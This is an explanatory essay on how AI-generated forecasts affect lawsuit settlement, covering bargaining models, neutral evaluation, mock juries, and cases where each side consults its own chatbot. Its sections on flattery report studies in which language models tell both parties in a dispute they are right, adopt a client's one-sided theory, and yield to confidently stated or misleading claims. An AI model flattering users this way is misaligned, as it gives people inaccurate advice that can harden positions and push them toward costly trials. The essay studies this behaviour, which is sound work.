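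Suppose both sides agree on the facts, such as the terms on which someone worked for a company, but disagree about whether a court would treat that person as an employee. Past decisions on similar arrangements are directly relevant, and neither side knows much that the other doesn't, so both have good reason to give a forecast a lot of weight.

Disputes over which rule applies are harder to forecast because the best evidence would be earlier rulings on the same point, and there may be none. Parties probably wouldn't dispute a point that courts had already ruled on many times.

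Niblett and Yoon's division seems right about where forecasts will do best, but it probably understates what forecasts can do in factual disputes. A forecast based on similar cases reflects how often courts believed the plaintiffs. That is useful to a plaintiff who is 81% sure of being believed mainly because she is the one telling the story. She should give it less weight if she has strong evidence that most of those plaintiffs lacked. Niblett and Yoon's argument also mainly concerns tools that learn from public information. Current language models can read witness statements and internal documents too, so if the parties have exchanged their evidence and give all of it to one system, fewer of the deciding facts remain private. How a witness will come across in court is still hard to judge from a file.

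Niblett and Yoon have a commercial interest in the subject. They founded Blue J with their colleague Benjamin Alarie in 2015, and its first product was an AI system for predicting the outcome of tax cases. By 2025 it was selling tax specialists a chatbot built on language models, according to Jackman Law's *U of T spinout led by Benjamin Alarie raises $167-million* (2025). Their caution about AI in litigation runs against that interest, though they consider AI most suitable for the kind of dispute that Blue J first set out to predict.

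### Waiting for a forecast

The analysis so far assumes that the parties don't expect the forecast. If they know one is coming, they can settle before it arrives or wait for it, and optimistic parties have a reason to wait.

The reason is clearest when the forecast is always right, an extreme case that *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) analyzes. If the forecast shows that the plaintiff will win, the parties settle for J plus half the difference between their trial costs, here $105,000. If it shows that she will lose, she drops the case and receives nothing.

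Suppose a plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 60% and the defendant puts it at 35%. If no forecast is coming, they can settle today for any amount between $50,000 and $55,000. But suppose a perfect forecast will arrive in six months, and keeping the case open costs each side $1,000 a month. The plaintiff sees a 60% chance of receiving $105,000, less $6,000 in costs, so she won't settle today for less than $57,000. The defendant sees a 35% chance of paying $105,000, plus $6,000 in costs, and so won't offer more than $42,750. Both prefer to wait because each thinks the forecast will probably favor their own side.

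Vasserman and Yildiz built a model of this kind of delay. Their parties exchange offers until a fixed trial date, and at any time decisive public evidence, such as a surveillance tape, may turn up and show what the judge will decide. The parties settle as soon as it does. Until then, they keep waiting if the cost of waiting is less than the product of the belief gap, the chance that evidence arrives in that time, and the settlement they would reach if it showed liability.

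If waiting costs each side $1,000 a month, the parties have equal bargaining power and the evidence has a 10% chance of arriving each month, the model gives two thresholds for the running example's stakes and trial costs. Parties less than 19 points apart settle at once. Parties between 19 and 30 points apart wait for the evidence and, if it never comes, settle just before the trial. Parties more than 30 points apart go to trial unless the evidence arrives first.

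The prospect of new evidence therefore helps some litigants and hurts others. If the trial is a year away, a pair 40 points apart has a 72% chance of avoiding it, compared with no chance if no evidence could arrive. A pair 25 points apart would otherwise have settled on the first day at no cost. Instead, they wait about seven months on average and spend about $14,000 between them, nearly half the cost of a trial, before settling.

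When the plaintiff has the stronger bargaining position, even mildly optimistic parties may wait to settle until a fixed time before trial, so postponing the trial only delays settlement further. When the defendant is stronger, a distant trial date encourages the parties to settle immediately.

An imperfect forecast causes the same problem on a smaller scale. The plaintiff, who puts her chance of winning at 60%, expects a calibrated forecast to come out near 60% on average, leaving her own estimate unchanged and bringing the defendant's up towards it. The defendant expects it to come out near 35% and bring the plaintiff's estimate down. If both will give the forecast a weight of 50% and then split the settlement range equally, the plaintiff expects to settle for about $58,750 and the defendant for about $46,250. This $12,500 difference is the weight w times the gap between their estimates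 times the stakes, and the parties will wait for the forecast if waiting costs them less than that. If they gave the forecast half as much weight, they would be willing to wait only half as long.

The weight the parties give a forecast therefore closes the gap between their expectations after it arrives, but also makes them hold out for it beforehand. Vasserman and Yildiz similarly find that, when evidence can be imperfect, more precise evidence leads to longer delays and more cases without a settlement.

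Vasserman and Yildiz have only indirect evidence that real parties behave this way. Their model predicts that many settlements will come right at the deadline, and they cite a finding that 70% of civil cases in Arizona settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the date itself. But they acknowledge that models in which one side has private information also predict many late settlements. They also did not study computed forecasts, and a litigant who would wait for a surveillance tape might not wait for a forecast.

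If the model is roughly right, a court should provide its forecast as early as it can. Vasserman and Yildiz give the same advice about discovery, because when both sides know that evidence will come late, they may put off settling until it arrives. Litigants who can get a forecast from a language model at any time have no reason to wait for one, unless both sides expect a much better forecast once more documents are on file. That expectation may often be wrong, since the forecasts that Lera and colleagues studied became hardly any more certain as a case's record grew.

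### Older ways of giving both sides the same estimate

Courts gave both sides a common estimate long before AI could produce one. In early neutral evaluation, an expert, usually a lawyer, reviews a case soon after filing. An article on JD Supra, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, explains that the expert identifies each side's strengths and weaknesses and estimates the likely result of a trial. The estimate binds nobody. In the Northern District of California, neutral evaluation is one of four non-binding procedures from which litigants in most civil cases must normally take part in one, according to the Justice Department's *Overview of the ADR Multi-Option Program*. (ADR stands for alternative dispute resolution.)

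Neutral evaluation is less common than mediation, in which a third party helps the two sides negotiate. Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018), in *The New Settlement Tools*, report that 63 of the 94 federal district courts allowed judges to require mediation in 2012, while 23 authorized some form of neutral evaluation. Mediators seldom forecast the outcome, and nearly half of lawyers think it inappropriate for them to recommend a particular settlement. Parties may also distrust a mediator's estimate because they know the mediator wants them to settle and may shade it to get them to do so.

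Litigants could have the same suspicion about a court's forecast, because courts have an interest in clearing their dockets. A court could partly address this by publishing how its past forecasts turned out. Few mediators could do that, because they make too few predictions and can't check them in cases that settle.

Chao and colleagues propose online mock juries as a more trustworthy signal. Each side presents its case in a video of about 15 minutes or, for smaller claims, a short written statement. A neutral rules on objections to evidence and adds instructions on the law. If it is unclear whether the judge would admit a key document, the neutral can run the case both with and without it. Several hundred people recruited online then decide who should win and how much the defendant should pay.

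The large number of jurors matters because traditional mock juries have only 12 to 36 members. If 40% of 24 jurors side with the plaintiff, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. With 800 jurors, it is 3 to 4 points. This margin covers only chance differences in who is on the panel. A mock jury that watches a 15-minute video may respond differently from a real jury that sits through a week of testimony, and recruiting more people will not correct that. Chao and colleagues say researchers still need to test how well mock juries' responses match those of real ones.

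In the worked example, 324 of 800 jurors, or 40.5%, find the defendant liable and award an average of $1.42 million, which gives an expected value of $575,100. But the share of jurors who favor the plaintiff is not the plaintiff's chance of winning, because real jurors deliberate and decide as a group. Suppose a jury of 12 drawn from the same population always adopts the view of its initial majority, and even splits go each way half the time. The plaintiff would then win only about 26% of trials, and the claim would be worth about $366,000. Real juries don't follow this rule exactly, but parties who relied on the $575,100 figure could settle for far too much.

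Mock juries have an advantage in the factual disputes that Niblett and Yoon consider least suitable for AI, because jurors hear both versions of events and decide which to believe. Each side also writes its own presentation, so neither can easily complain that the jurors never heard its best point. A language model could read the same two presentations at much lower cost, but it would have to predict jurors' reactions, which the parties can observe with a mock jury.

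Chao and colleagues report no data on whether mock juries lead to more settlements, and all three are principals of Hugo Analytics, a company that sells case evaluations.

The evidence on neutral evaluation is better, but discouraging. The Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 required an independent study of several case-management methods. *An Evaluation of Mediation and Early Neutral Evaluation* (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996), the part on dispute resolution, was done for the research organization RAND and covered programs in six federal districts. It found no strong statistical evidence that the programs changed how long cases took, according to a summary by the Resolution Systems Institute, a nonprofit that works on court mediation. The programs may still have had an effect, and a program could raise the number of settlements without shortening the average case. Lawyers in Northern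 California reported that neutral evaluations changed their assessments, but such a change may be too small to bring about a settlement, as with any weight below 25% in the running example.

In another program, most cases settled even after a party rejected a shared estimate. In three courts, a panel of lawyers heard brief presentations and proposed an award, and cases in which a party turned down an award of less than $25,000 could go to mediation. The Resolution Systems Institute reports that of the 93 cases in the evaluation, 40% settled before mediation and 55% went through it. Of the mediated cases, 71% settled, for a total of about four in five. The rejected figure may still have served as a starting point for negotiations. But small claims often settle anyway, and without a comparison group the data don't show how many of these settlements the panel or the mediators caused.

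The strongest evidence that a shared forecast can itself change behavior comes from Mexico's largest labor court. Sadka, Seira and Woodruff (2018), in *Information and Bargaining through Agents*, found that personalized predictions doubled settlement rates there, but only when the worker was present.

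## When each side consults a different AI

A plaintiff can now describe her dispute to ChatGPT and get a forecast in an evening, without waiting for a court. The defendant's insurer can run the same claim through its own valuation software. The two answers may be far apart, and neither side has to show the other its result.

### The arithmetic of two forecasts

Let q_P be the forecast that the plaintiff consults and q_D the one that the defendant consults, both for the chance that the plaintiff wins. If each side gives its own forecast the weight w, the same subtraction as with a shared forecast gives

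new belief gap = (1 − w)(p_P − p_D) + w(q_P − q_D)

When the two sides consult different AIs, the new gap between their predictions is a weighted average of the old gap and the difference between the AIs' forecasts. The gap grows whenever the forecasts differ by more than the parties did. If both sides see the same forecast, that difference is zero, so more trust in the forecast always brings them closer.

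In the running example, the parties start 40 points apart. Suppose the plaintiff's tool puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 80%, the defendant's tool puts it at 30%, and each side moves halfway toward its own tool's estimate. Their estimates become 77.5% and 32.5%, a gap of 45 points. The plaintiff now wants at least $67,500 and the defendant will pay at most $52,500, so they are $15,000 apart instead of $10,000.

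| Weight on own forecast | Gap if the forecasts agree | Gap if they differ by 20 points | Gap if they differ by 50 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| 25% | 30 points | 35 points | 42.5 points |
| 50% | 20 points | 30 points | 45 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 25 points | 47.5 points |
| 100% | 0 points | 20 points | 50 points |

The case can settle if the parties' own estimates are no more than 30 points apart. Forecasts 20 points apart are therefore still useful, but the parties have to trust them twice as much as they would a shared forecast.

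The chance of settlement depends heavily on why the forecasts differ. Suppose each tool is typically off by 15 points, with errors that follow a bell curve and don't depend on who is asking. If both sides in the example move halfway towards their own tool's forecast, they can settle as long as the plaintiff's forecast is no more than 20 points above the defendant's, which happens about 83% of the time. If each tool also leans 10 points towards its user, that falls to 50%. Leaning tools are also more likely to prevent settlements that were already possible. Among pairs of litigants who start only 20 points apart, two neutral tools would push about 3% past the 30-point limit, and two leaning tools about 17%.

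### Different records and different stories

Insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers buy software trained on different cases. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers, Plaintiff Bar Wage AI Arms Race*, an industry commentary, insurers' tools draw on millions of closed claims and private settlements that never appear in a public docket. EvenUp, which serves plaintiffs' lawyers, has gathered settlement data from more than 2,000 firms.

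An insurer's tool and a plaintiff firm's tool can each be right about their own records and still disagree. Suppose that half the people with the same injury have no lawyer and settle for $20,000 on average, while the other half have one and settle for $50,000. The insurer's records cover everyone and average $35,000. The plaintiff firms' records cover only their own clients and average $50,000. On a $100,000 claim, that $15,000 gap has the same effect as a 15-point difference in the chance of winning. The gap would disappear if the insurer's tool took account of whether the claimant had a lawyer, as good tools probably do. Nobody outside the companies seems to have compared the two kinds of tool on the same claims.

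Training data matter less when both sides are ordinary people, because they probably use the same chatbot. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 Reddit posts by people who had used AI for a legal problem, and 90% of the posts mentioned ChatGPT. If two such people get different answers, it is more likely because they told the chatbot different things.

People leave out facts that matter even when they don't mean to mislead. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 16 undergraduates two minutes to read the facts of a real Chinese civil case. Playing the plaintiff, the students then described the case from memory to an imaginary legal assistant and asked whether the claims would succeed. The eight law students mentioned 86.6% of the details that experts considered key to the dispute. The other eight students mentioned 68.1%, though their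 descriptions were almost as long.

The experiment was small, and real litigants know their own cases far better than these students did. But litigants also have a motive to leave out unfavorable facts, so their accounts may be no more complete than the students'.

A careful adviser would notice missing facts and ask about them. When three leading language models received incomplete accounts, they pointed out the missing information in only 4% to 7% of their replies and predicted the verdict outright in 34% to 41%. Zhang, Li and colleagues then tested ten models on 432 judgments and instructed them to ask questions whenever they needed more facts. Asking generally improved the predictions, but on average the models still scored 24% lower than with complete accounts.

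Even a neutral system can therefore produce two different forecasts for the same case, each reasonable given the facts behind it. The parties are unlikely to attribute the difference to those facts, because each party's forecast seems to come from outside the dispute.

### Flattery and leading questions

Language models also tend to agree with the person using them, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The most direct way to test for it in a dispute is to tell a model the same story from both sides. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had sided with the poster in every case. The models had to give a one-word verdict on the poster's account, and then on a version written from the other person's side.

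A model contradicted itself if it cleared both people. Klem and Peters ran the test through consumer apps and the interface for software developers.

| Model | Cleared both sides, consumer app | Cleared both sides, developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

These are private quarrels, and a model might be more careful about a lawsuit. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, for three of the four models, the consumer app was about twice as likely as the developer interface to tell both sides they were not at fault. People without lawyers mostly use the apps, while companies tend to build software on the developer interface, so the party without a lawyer may get more flattery.

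Legal consultations show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less direct. In *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 25 legal experts wrote two versions of each of 461 Chinese and American court cases, one with what the client believed and one with what the court found. The two versions conflicted on more than two-thirds of the facts. One AI system played the client and answered from the client's version. The model under test played the lawyer, had up to ten turns to ask questions, and then wrote a memo.

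The best of the 26 models, GPT-5.5, covered 84% of the facts in its memos but treated only 58% of them in line with the court record. In a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts but treated 10% correctly. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages, without first checking whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues interpret the gap between these scores as a sign of sycophancy. But the test had no version in which a neutral person described the same case, so weak legal reasoning could also explain the gap. The pay dispute is better evidence of sycophancy, because the model made the same mistake as the client.

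How a litigant words the question also affects the answer. A tenant might write "My landlord clearly broke the lease, so how much will I win?" while the landlord might ask whether the tenant has any case at all. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put 42,000 factual questions to 14 models and added correct or incorrect opinions in the user's voice. Every model was susceptible to these opinions. The most influential factors were how confidently the user stated the opinion, whom the user attributed it to, and whether the user presented it as a view they shared with the model. Claims of expertise made little difference. This is a problem for forecasts because overconfident litigants are the most likely to phrase their questions confidently.

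In *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), six models also tended to agree more with a position when the question nudged them towards it. The effect varied widely between models. On moral judgments, a Mistral model scored four times as high as Claude Sonnet on the study's measure of sycophancy.

Seo and colleagues found that larger models were better at resisting a user's wrong opinion, so part of this problem may shrink as models improve. Errors caused by misleading legal sources may be harder to fix. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026), accuracy on legal questions fell from 35.7% to 14.8% as the researchers added more misleading authorities, and a model with 120 billion parameters was worse at resisting them than one with 8 billion. Larger models make better use of the sources they receive, including bad ones. A litigant who pastes in a one-sided demand letter and asks for the odds is giving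 the model a milder form of the same misleading material.

Flattery can also harden a person's position. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. Lawsuits usually begin between people in that frame of mind. However, the study compared two kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether talking to an ordinary chatbot is worse than talking to nobody.

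### Chance variation and repeated asking

Two people could give a model the same neutrally worded account and still get different answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. Each case was summarized with equally strong arguments for both parties, and each model was asked 20 times who should win, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Different models named the same winner only 70% to 79% of the time, so two parties using different models could expect opposite answers in 21% to 30% of such cases.

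These were very hard cases, and the models' picks matched the real result only about half the time. A well-calibrated forecast would often have been close to 50%, and two litigants who both received that forecast would have had little to disagree about. Some of the instability therefore comes from asking the models for a winner instead of a probability.

Neutral rewording has a similar effect. In *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), rephrasing a question without changing the facts or law altered the predicted verdict in 14% to 23% of European human-rights cases, depending on the model. The percentages imply only about 30 cases per model, so these figures are imprecise.

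Newer models still have this problem. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested systems such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on eligibility rules with exceptions inside exceptions. On one case, GPT-5.4 was right on every run and Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong on every run. Some results also failed to replicate six weeks later with the same prompt, so a plaintiff who asked in March and a defendant who asked in May might have used different versions of the same model without knowing it.

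Chance variation does little harm on its own, because it helps the plaintiff as often as the defendant. It becomes harmful when people keep asking until they like the answer. Suppose a model favors the plaintiff in 14 of 20 answers. A defendant who asks up to three times has about a 66% chance of getting at least one favorable answer.

The same thing happens with probabilities. If repeated answers typically vary by 10 points, a side that asks five times and remembers only the most favorable answer will remember one about 12 points better for it than the model's average. When both sides do this, their remembered forecasts are about 23 points apart, even though the model is not biased toward either side. In the running example, parties who gave these forecasts half weight would end up about 32 points apart and go to trial. If each had asked only once, they would have been 20 points apart on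 average, close enough to settle.

It is unknown how often opposing litigants consult different AIs. Fifteen people in Owens and colleagues' sample consulted several models, but they did so to catch errors, and one described making the models "argue with each other". Comparing models is a good habit if the user takes their disagreements seriously. Only 17% of the posts mentioned any independent check of the AI's advice, though some people may have checked without saying so.

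### What lawyers and mediators report

Lawyers say these problems already appear in settlement talks. Attorneys in Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks* (November 2026) complain that AI gives clients unrealistic expectations, brings wrong or irrelevant case law into the talks, and makes clients second-guess their lawyers more often. Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research* reports that a federal judge in Connecticut has urged lawyers to push back against such clients, because the technology "aims to please".

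These lawyers are in a good position to see the problem, but they don't see all of it. A client whose chatbot agrees with the lawyer has no reason to mention the chatbot, so lawyers mostly hear about the conflicts. Lawyers also have something to lose when clients get a free second opinion, and clients who second-guess their lawyers are sometimes right.

Insurers have a different complaint, and a more obvious interest in making it because they pay the settlements. Rabb (2026), in *The Big Data/AI 'Revolution' Is Driving Up Verdicts, Settlements*, an article for the insurance trade press, links higher payouts to plaintiffs' use of data and AI. Higher payouts don't show that bargaining has failed. If plaintiffs used to accept too little because they didn't know what their claims were worth, better information would raise settlements without causing more trials.

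Some mediators report the opposite. Grippa (2025), in *AI and mediation*, says clients are more likely to listen to settlement values backed by data. She works for a company that sells mediation, and she is describing figures that lawyers and mediators use to prepare for talks, which may be better than those a client gets at home.

A chatbot seems to have helped end a deadlock in a lease dispute mediated by Myer Sankary. The landlord wanted $550,000, and the guarantor of the lease refused to pay more than $120,000. Sankary asked ChatGPT for a figure, and it suggested $275,000. According to the Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation*, he kept the number secret but asked both sides to agree to accept it if they reached an impasse. They agreed, resumed bargaining, and settled for $270,000.

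The forecast cannot have changed anyone's estimate, because neither side saw it. It worked as a threat, since both sides preferred a price they had chosen to one they couldn't predict. The figure was exactly half of the landlord's demand, so ChatGPT may have done little more than halve it. But there was only one forecast, and it belonged to neither party. If each client had brought their own, they might have spent the session arguing about whose chatbot was better.

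*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a lawsuit pending in Illinois over a settlement that a claimant tried to undo. The insurer Nippon Life says that a woman settled her disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. The lawyer told her that the release she had signed ruled this out. Nippon alleges that she then turned to a chatbot for help, and it is suing OpenAI for allegedly practicing law without a license. These are one party's allegations, and she might have tried to reopen the settlement without AI.

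Nobody appears to have counted how many settlement offers litigants refuse on a chatbot's advice. The closest measurement is in *The New Pro Se* (2026), which examined federal complaints by people without lawyers and found that those a detector flagged as AI-written did worse in court than the rest. The paper suggests that chatbots may make weak claims look viable to the people who hold them, but it also offers a simpler explanation, that people file weaker claims when drafting is easier. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and they provide little evidence about settlement talks.

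### When a chatbot corrects its user

The best evidence suggests that flattering advice usually doesn't make people disagree more. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market and updating a belief after new evidence. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly gave them no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to be more flattering.

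The ordinary chatbot was biased toward the user's initial leaning, making 63% more arguments for it than against it. Yet it narrowed the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with no chatbot. The more flattering version also narrowed the gap, but by less. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected AI advice to push people further apart.

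The two-forecast formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the plaintiff's true chance of winning is 55% and a chatbot shifts its forecast 10 points in favor of whoever is asking. It tells the plaintiff 65% and the defendant 45%. Those forecasts are 20 points apart, but the parties began 40 points apart, so each side gets a less favorable forecast than its own. Flattery widens the gap only when the chatbot overstates its user's chances by more than the user already does.

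The effect therefore depends on who is asking. The plaintiff in the example overrates her chance by 20 points, so even a flattering chatbot would correct her. The lawyers in Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' survey were too optimistic by only 7 points on average, and the same chatbot would make someone like them even more optimistic. So chatbots may do the most good for naive litigants and the most harm to clients who already have sensible advice. That would explain why lawyers, who meet only the second group, have a poor opinion of chatbots.

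Conlon and Schwardmann suggest another reason, which is that people who expect flattery can discount it. In their experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than those who used it less. A plaintiff who knows that her chatbot adds 10 points to her chance of winning can subtract them. Flattery then misleads only people who get more of it than they expect.

Both groups in the experiment read the same description of each task, so nobody could omit an awkward fact, as a litigant might. Participants also had only mild leanings and no opponent to resent. The shared description seems the more serious limitation, because one-sided accounts can produce very different forecasts even from a chatbot that never flatters. None of the tasks was legal, either. The result is good evidence that sycophancy alone need not polarize people, but weaker evidence that two litigants with their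 own chatbots will converge.

Chatbots also help some people who would otherwise have had no advice. In one of the Reddit posts, a landlord dropped a fee minutes after getting a formal letter that cited the law. Among the posts that described a clear result, good outcomes outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1, but people are much more likely to post about a win, so the ratio is weak evidence of success rates. Comparing groups is a little more informative. Users reported a good outcome in 46% of disputes with companies and institutions, but in only 26% of those against an individual with a lawyer. A formal letter may work best on opponents who have nobody to tell them how strong the claim is.

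There is less evidence that chatbots expose bad advice from lawyers. The incentives of hourly billing make it plausible, but complaints that clients now question their lawyers more often don't show whether the lawyers were right. Testing this would require comparing the lawyer's and the chatbot's estimates with the court's decision in the same cases.

A litigant can check whether a chatbot is flattering her by starting a new conversation and describing the dispute as her opponent would. For example, a chatbot might give the plaintiff a 75% chance of winning when she tells her own side and a 35% chance when she tells the defendant's. If it favours whoever is speaking by the same amount each time, averaging the two estimates removes the bias and gives 55%. She has to make the other side's case honestly, much like the students who listed the weaknesses in their own case. No one seems to have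 tested this method on real lawsuits.

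## When only one side has the forecast

In many disputes only one side has a forecast, which gives it private information about the likely result. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, showed how private information can lead to a trial even if neither party is biased or overconfident.

### How one side's knowledge leads to trial

Take the $100,000 claim again, with trial costs of $10,000 for the plaintiff and $20,000 for the defendant. Suppose the plaintiff's chance of winning is equally likely to be 80% or 40%, and both parties know this. The defendant makes one offer, and if the plaintiff refuses it, the case goes to trial.

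If neither side knows which chance is correct, both use the average, 60%. The plaintiff expects $60,000 from a trial, less $10,000 in costs, so she will accept $50,000. The defendant offers that, and the case settles.

Now suppose only the plaintiff has the forecast. She will settle for no less than $70,000 if her chance of winning is 80%, but will take $30,000 if it is 40%. An offer of $70,000 would settle every case, while $30,000 would settle only the weak ones. The strong ones would go to trial, where the defendant would pay $80,000 on average plus $20,000 in costs. The low offer therefore costs the defendant half of $30,000 plus half of $100,000, or $65,000 on average. That is less than $70,000, so the defendant makes the low offer and half the cases go to trial.

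If the defendant has the tool too, it offers $70,000 in strong cases and $30,000 in weak ones, and they all settle.

| Who knows the true chance | Defendant's offer | Cases tried | Plaintiff's average result | Defendant's average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | $50,000 | None | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Plaintiff only | $30,000 | Half | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| Both sides | $70,000 or $30,000 | None | $50,000 | $50,000 |

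In this example, the plaintiff gains nothing on average from the forecast, while the defendant loses $15,000 a case, half of the $30,000 the two sides spend on each trial.

These trials happen because the defendant can't tell strong plaintiffs from weak ones, not because of optimism. A strong plaintiff puts her chance of winning at 80% and the defendant puts it at 60%, which is close enough that any payment between $70,000 and $80,000 would suit both. The defendant doesn't offer one because weak plaintiffs would accept it too.

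The low offer costs less when the share of weak cases is above (c_P + c_D) / (dJ + c_P + c_D), where d is the difference between the two possible chances of winning. In this example, the threshold is 30/70, or about 43%. A one-sided forecast is therefore most likely to cause trials when the claim is large and a trial is cheap, which is also true of mutual optimism.

A less precise forecast can be worth more to the side that has it. Suppose the tool could only sort cases into those the plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning and those she has a 50% chance of winning. The defendant would offer $60,000, which would settle every case, because a $40,000 offer would send the stronger cases to trial and cost it $65,000 on average. The plaintiff would get $10,000 more than she would without the tool. If the two forecasts are equally likely, the defendant switches to the low offer once they are more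 than 30 points apart. The plaintiff therefore gains from knowing slightly more than the defendant, but if she knows much more, the cost of the extra trials cancels the gain.

If only the plaintiff has the forecast, and her chance of winning could be anything between 40% and 80%, the defendant would do best to offer $60,000. The quarter of plaintiffs with a chance above 70% would go to trial, and plaintiffs would still gain about $11,000 on average from having the forecast.

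### Who bears the cost

The party that makes the offer also matters. *Settlement and Trial* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2014) describes Bebchuk's own model, in which the defendant knows how strong the case is and the plaintiff makes the demand. With the numbers above, if neither side had a forecast, the plaintiff would demand $80,000 and get it. If only the defendant has one, her best demand is $100,000. The defendant pays in strong cases and goes to trial in weak ones, where the plaintiff nets $30,000. Her average falls from $80,000 to $65,000, while the defendant's average cost stays at $80,000.

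In a third version, the informed party makes the demand. Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde showed in 1986 that a defendant can then infer what the plaintiff knows from her demand, because defendants refuse large demands more often. If they didn't, every plaintiff would demand a large amount. In the example, a plaintiff with a weak case demands $60,000 and gets it, while one with a strong case demands $100,000 and the defendant refuses four times out of seven. Plaintiffs then average about $71,400, compared with $80,000 if nobody had a forecast, so they are worse off on average for having it.

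In all three versions, the party that makes the offer bears the cost of the extra trials. Klerman and colleagues note that most models of settlement give one side full information and allow a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Real negotiators can make several offers and usually divide the savings from settling, so the two sides probably share that cost.

Engstrom and Gelbach (2020), in *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism*, instead find that defendants with forecasting software gain at plaintiffs' expense. In their extension of Bebchuk's model, plaintiffs keep making the same demands after defendants get the software. If the plaintiff in the example still demanded $80,000, the defendant would pay it when her case was strong and go to trial when it was weak. The defendant's average cost would fall to $70,000 and the plaintiff's average result to $55,000.

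That gain lasts only until she raises her demand to $100,000. Engstrom and Gelbach concede that their view can be disputed. Their view seems most plausible for people who sue once in their lives and don't know what software the other side uses. Such people are a large share of those who face insurers.

### Showing the forecast and keeping quiet

A plaintiff with an 80% forecast could avoid the trial by showing it to the defendant. If the two then split the settlement range equally, she gets $85,000 instead of the $70,000 she would net in court. A defendant who understands this will conclude that a plaintiff who doesn't show a forecast has a 40% one, and will settle with her for $45,000. Every case settles, and the defendant learns the forecast whether or not the plaintiff shows it, which economists call unraveling.

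In practice, disclosure may be only partial. In the model in *Sharing of Information Prior to Settlement or Litigation* (Shavell, 1989), plaintiffs whose expected judgments are above a threshold disclose them and settle for more than they would have by staying silent, while those below it disclose nothing.

A plaintiff's gain from disclosing a good forecast also depends on who makes the settlement offer. Daughety and Reinganum describe work by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino in which a plaintiff facing a take-it-or-leave-it offer would never pay to prove the strength of her claim. In the example, the defendant would respond to the proof by offering her $70,000, which is what she would net at trial anyway. If she made the demand herself, proof would raise her average payoff from about $82,900 to $100,000. So plaintiffs with some bargaining power are the ones with a reason to disclose good forecasts.

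### A forecast for sale

In Gans's model, a company sells the perfect forecast described earlier. The forecast leads to a settlement of $105,000 if the plaintiff will win and to no payment if she will lose. The buyer can prove what the forecast shows. The parties split any savings equally, and they can settle before either buys the forecast.

Suppose first that both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 60%. Without a forecast, they would settle for $65,000. With one, the expected payment is 60% of $105,000, or $63,000. The defendant gains $2,000 on average because a plaintiff who knows she will lose can no longer threaten it with the cost of a trial. The plaintiff loses the same amount, so only the defendant would buy the forecast.

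If the price is $1,000, nobody buys the forecast. Both sides know that the defendant is willing to buy it and that the $1,000 would be wasted, so they settle first for $63,500. The plaintiff gets $1,500 less because the forecast is for sale, even though no one has seen it. Gans concludes that a company could not sell forecasts case by case to parties who agree, and would probably sell subscriptions instead.

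The outcome changes when beliefs differ. In the running example, the parties would otherwise go to trial, where the plaintiff expects to net $65,000 and the defendant expects to spend $55,000. If either party buys the forecast, the plaintiff expects to receive 75% of $105,000, or $78,750, and the defendant expects to pay 35% of that amount, or $36,750. The plaintiff would therefore pay up to $13,750 for the forecast and the defendant up to $18,250. They can't avoid the purchase by settling first, because each expects the forecast to favor its own side.

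At a price between those two figures, only the defendant buys. If the forecast is that the plaintiff will lose, the defendant shows it to her and she drops the case. If the defendant shows her nothing, she infers that she will win, and they settle for $105,000. Either way there is no trial. A second copy would be worthless, since both sides already learn the result from the first.

Optimism makes the buyer overpay for the forecast. If the plaintiff's true chance is 55%, the forecast saves the defendant $17,250 by cutting the average cost from $75,000 to $57,750. A defendant who paid $18,000 for it would lose $750 on average, while the plaintiff would gain $12,750 without paying anything.

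### What the result depends on

Both sides must believe the forecast completely. The plaintiff who was 75% sure of winning would have to abandon her case after one unfavorable forecast, but experiments on self-serving bias suggest that many litigants would look for reasons to doubt the forecast instead.

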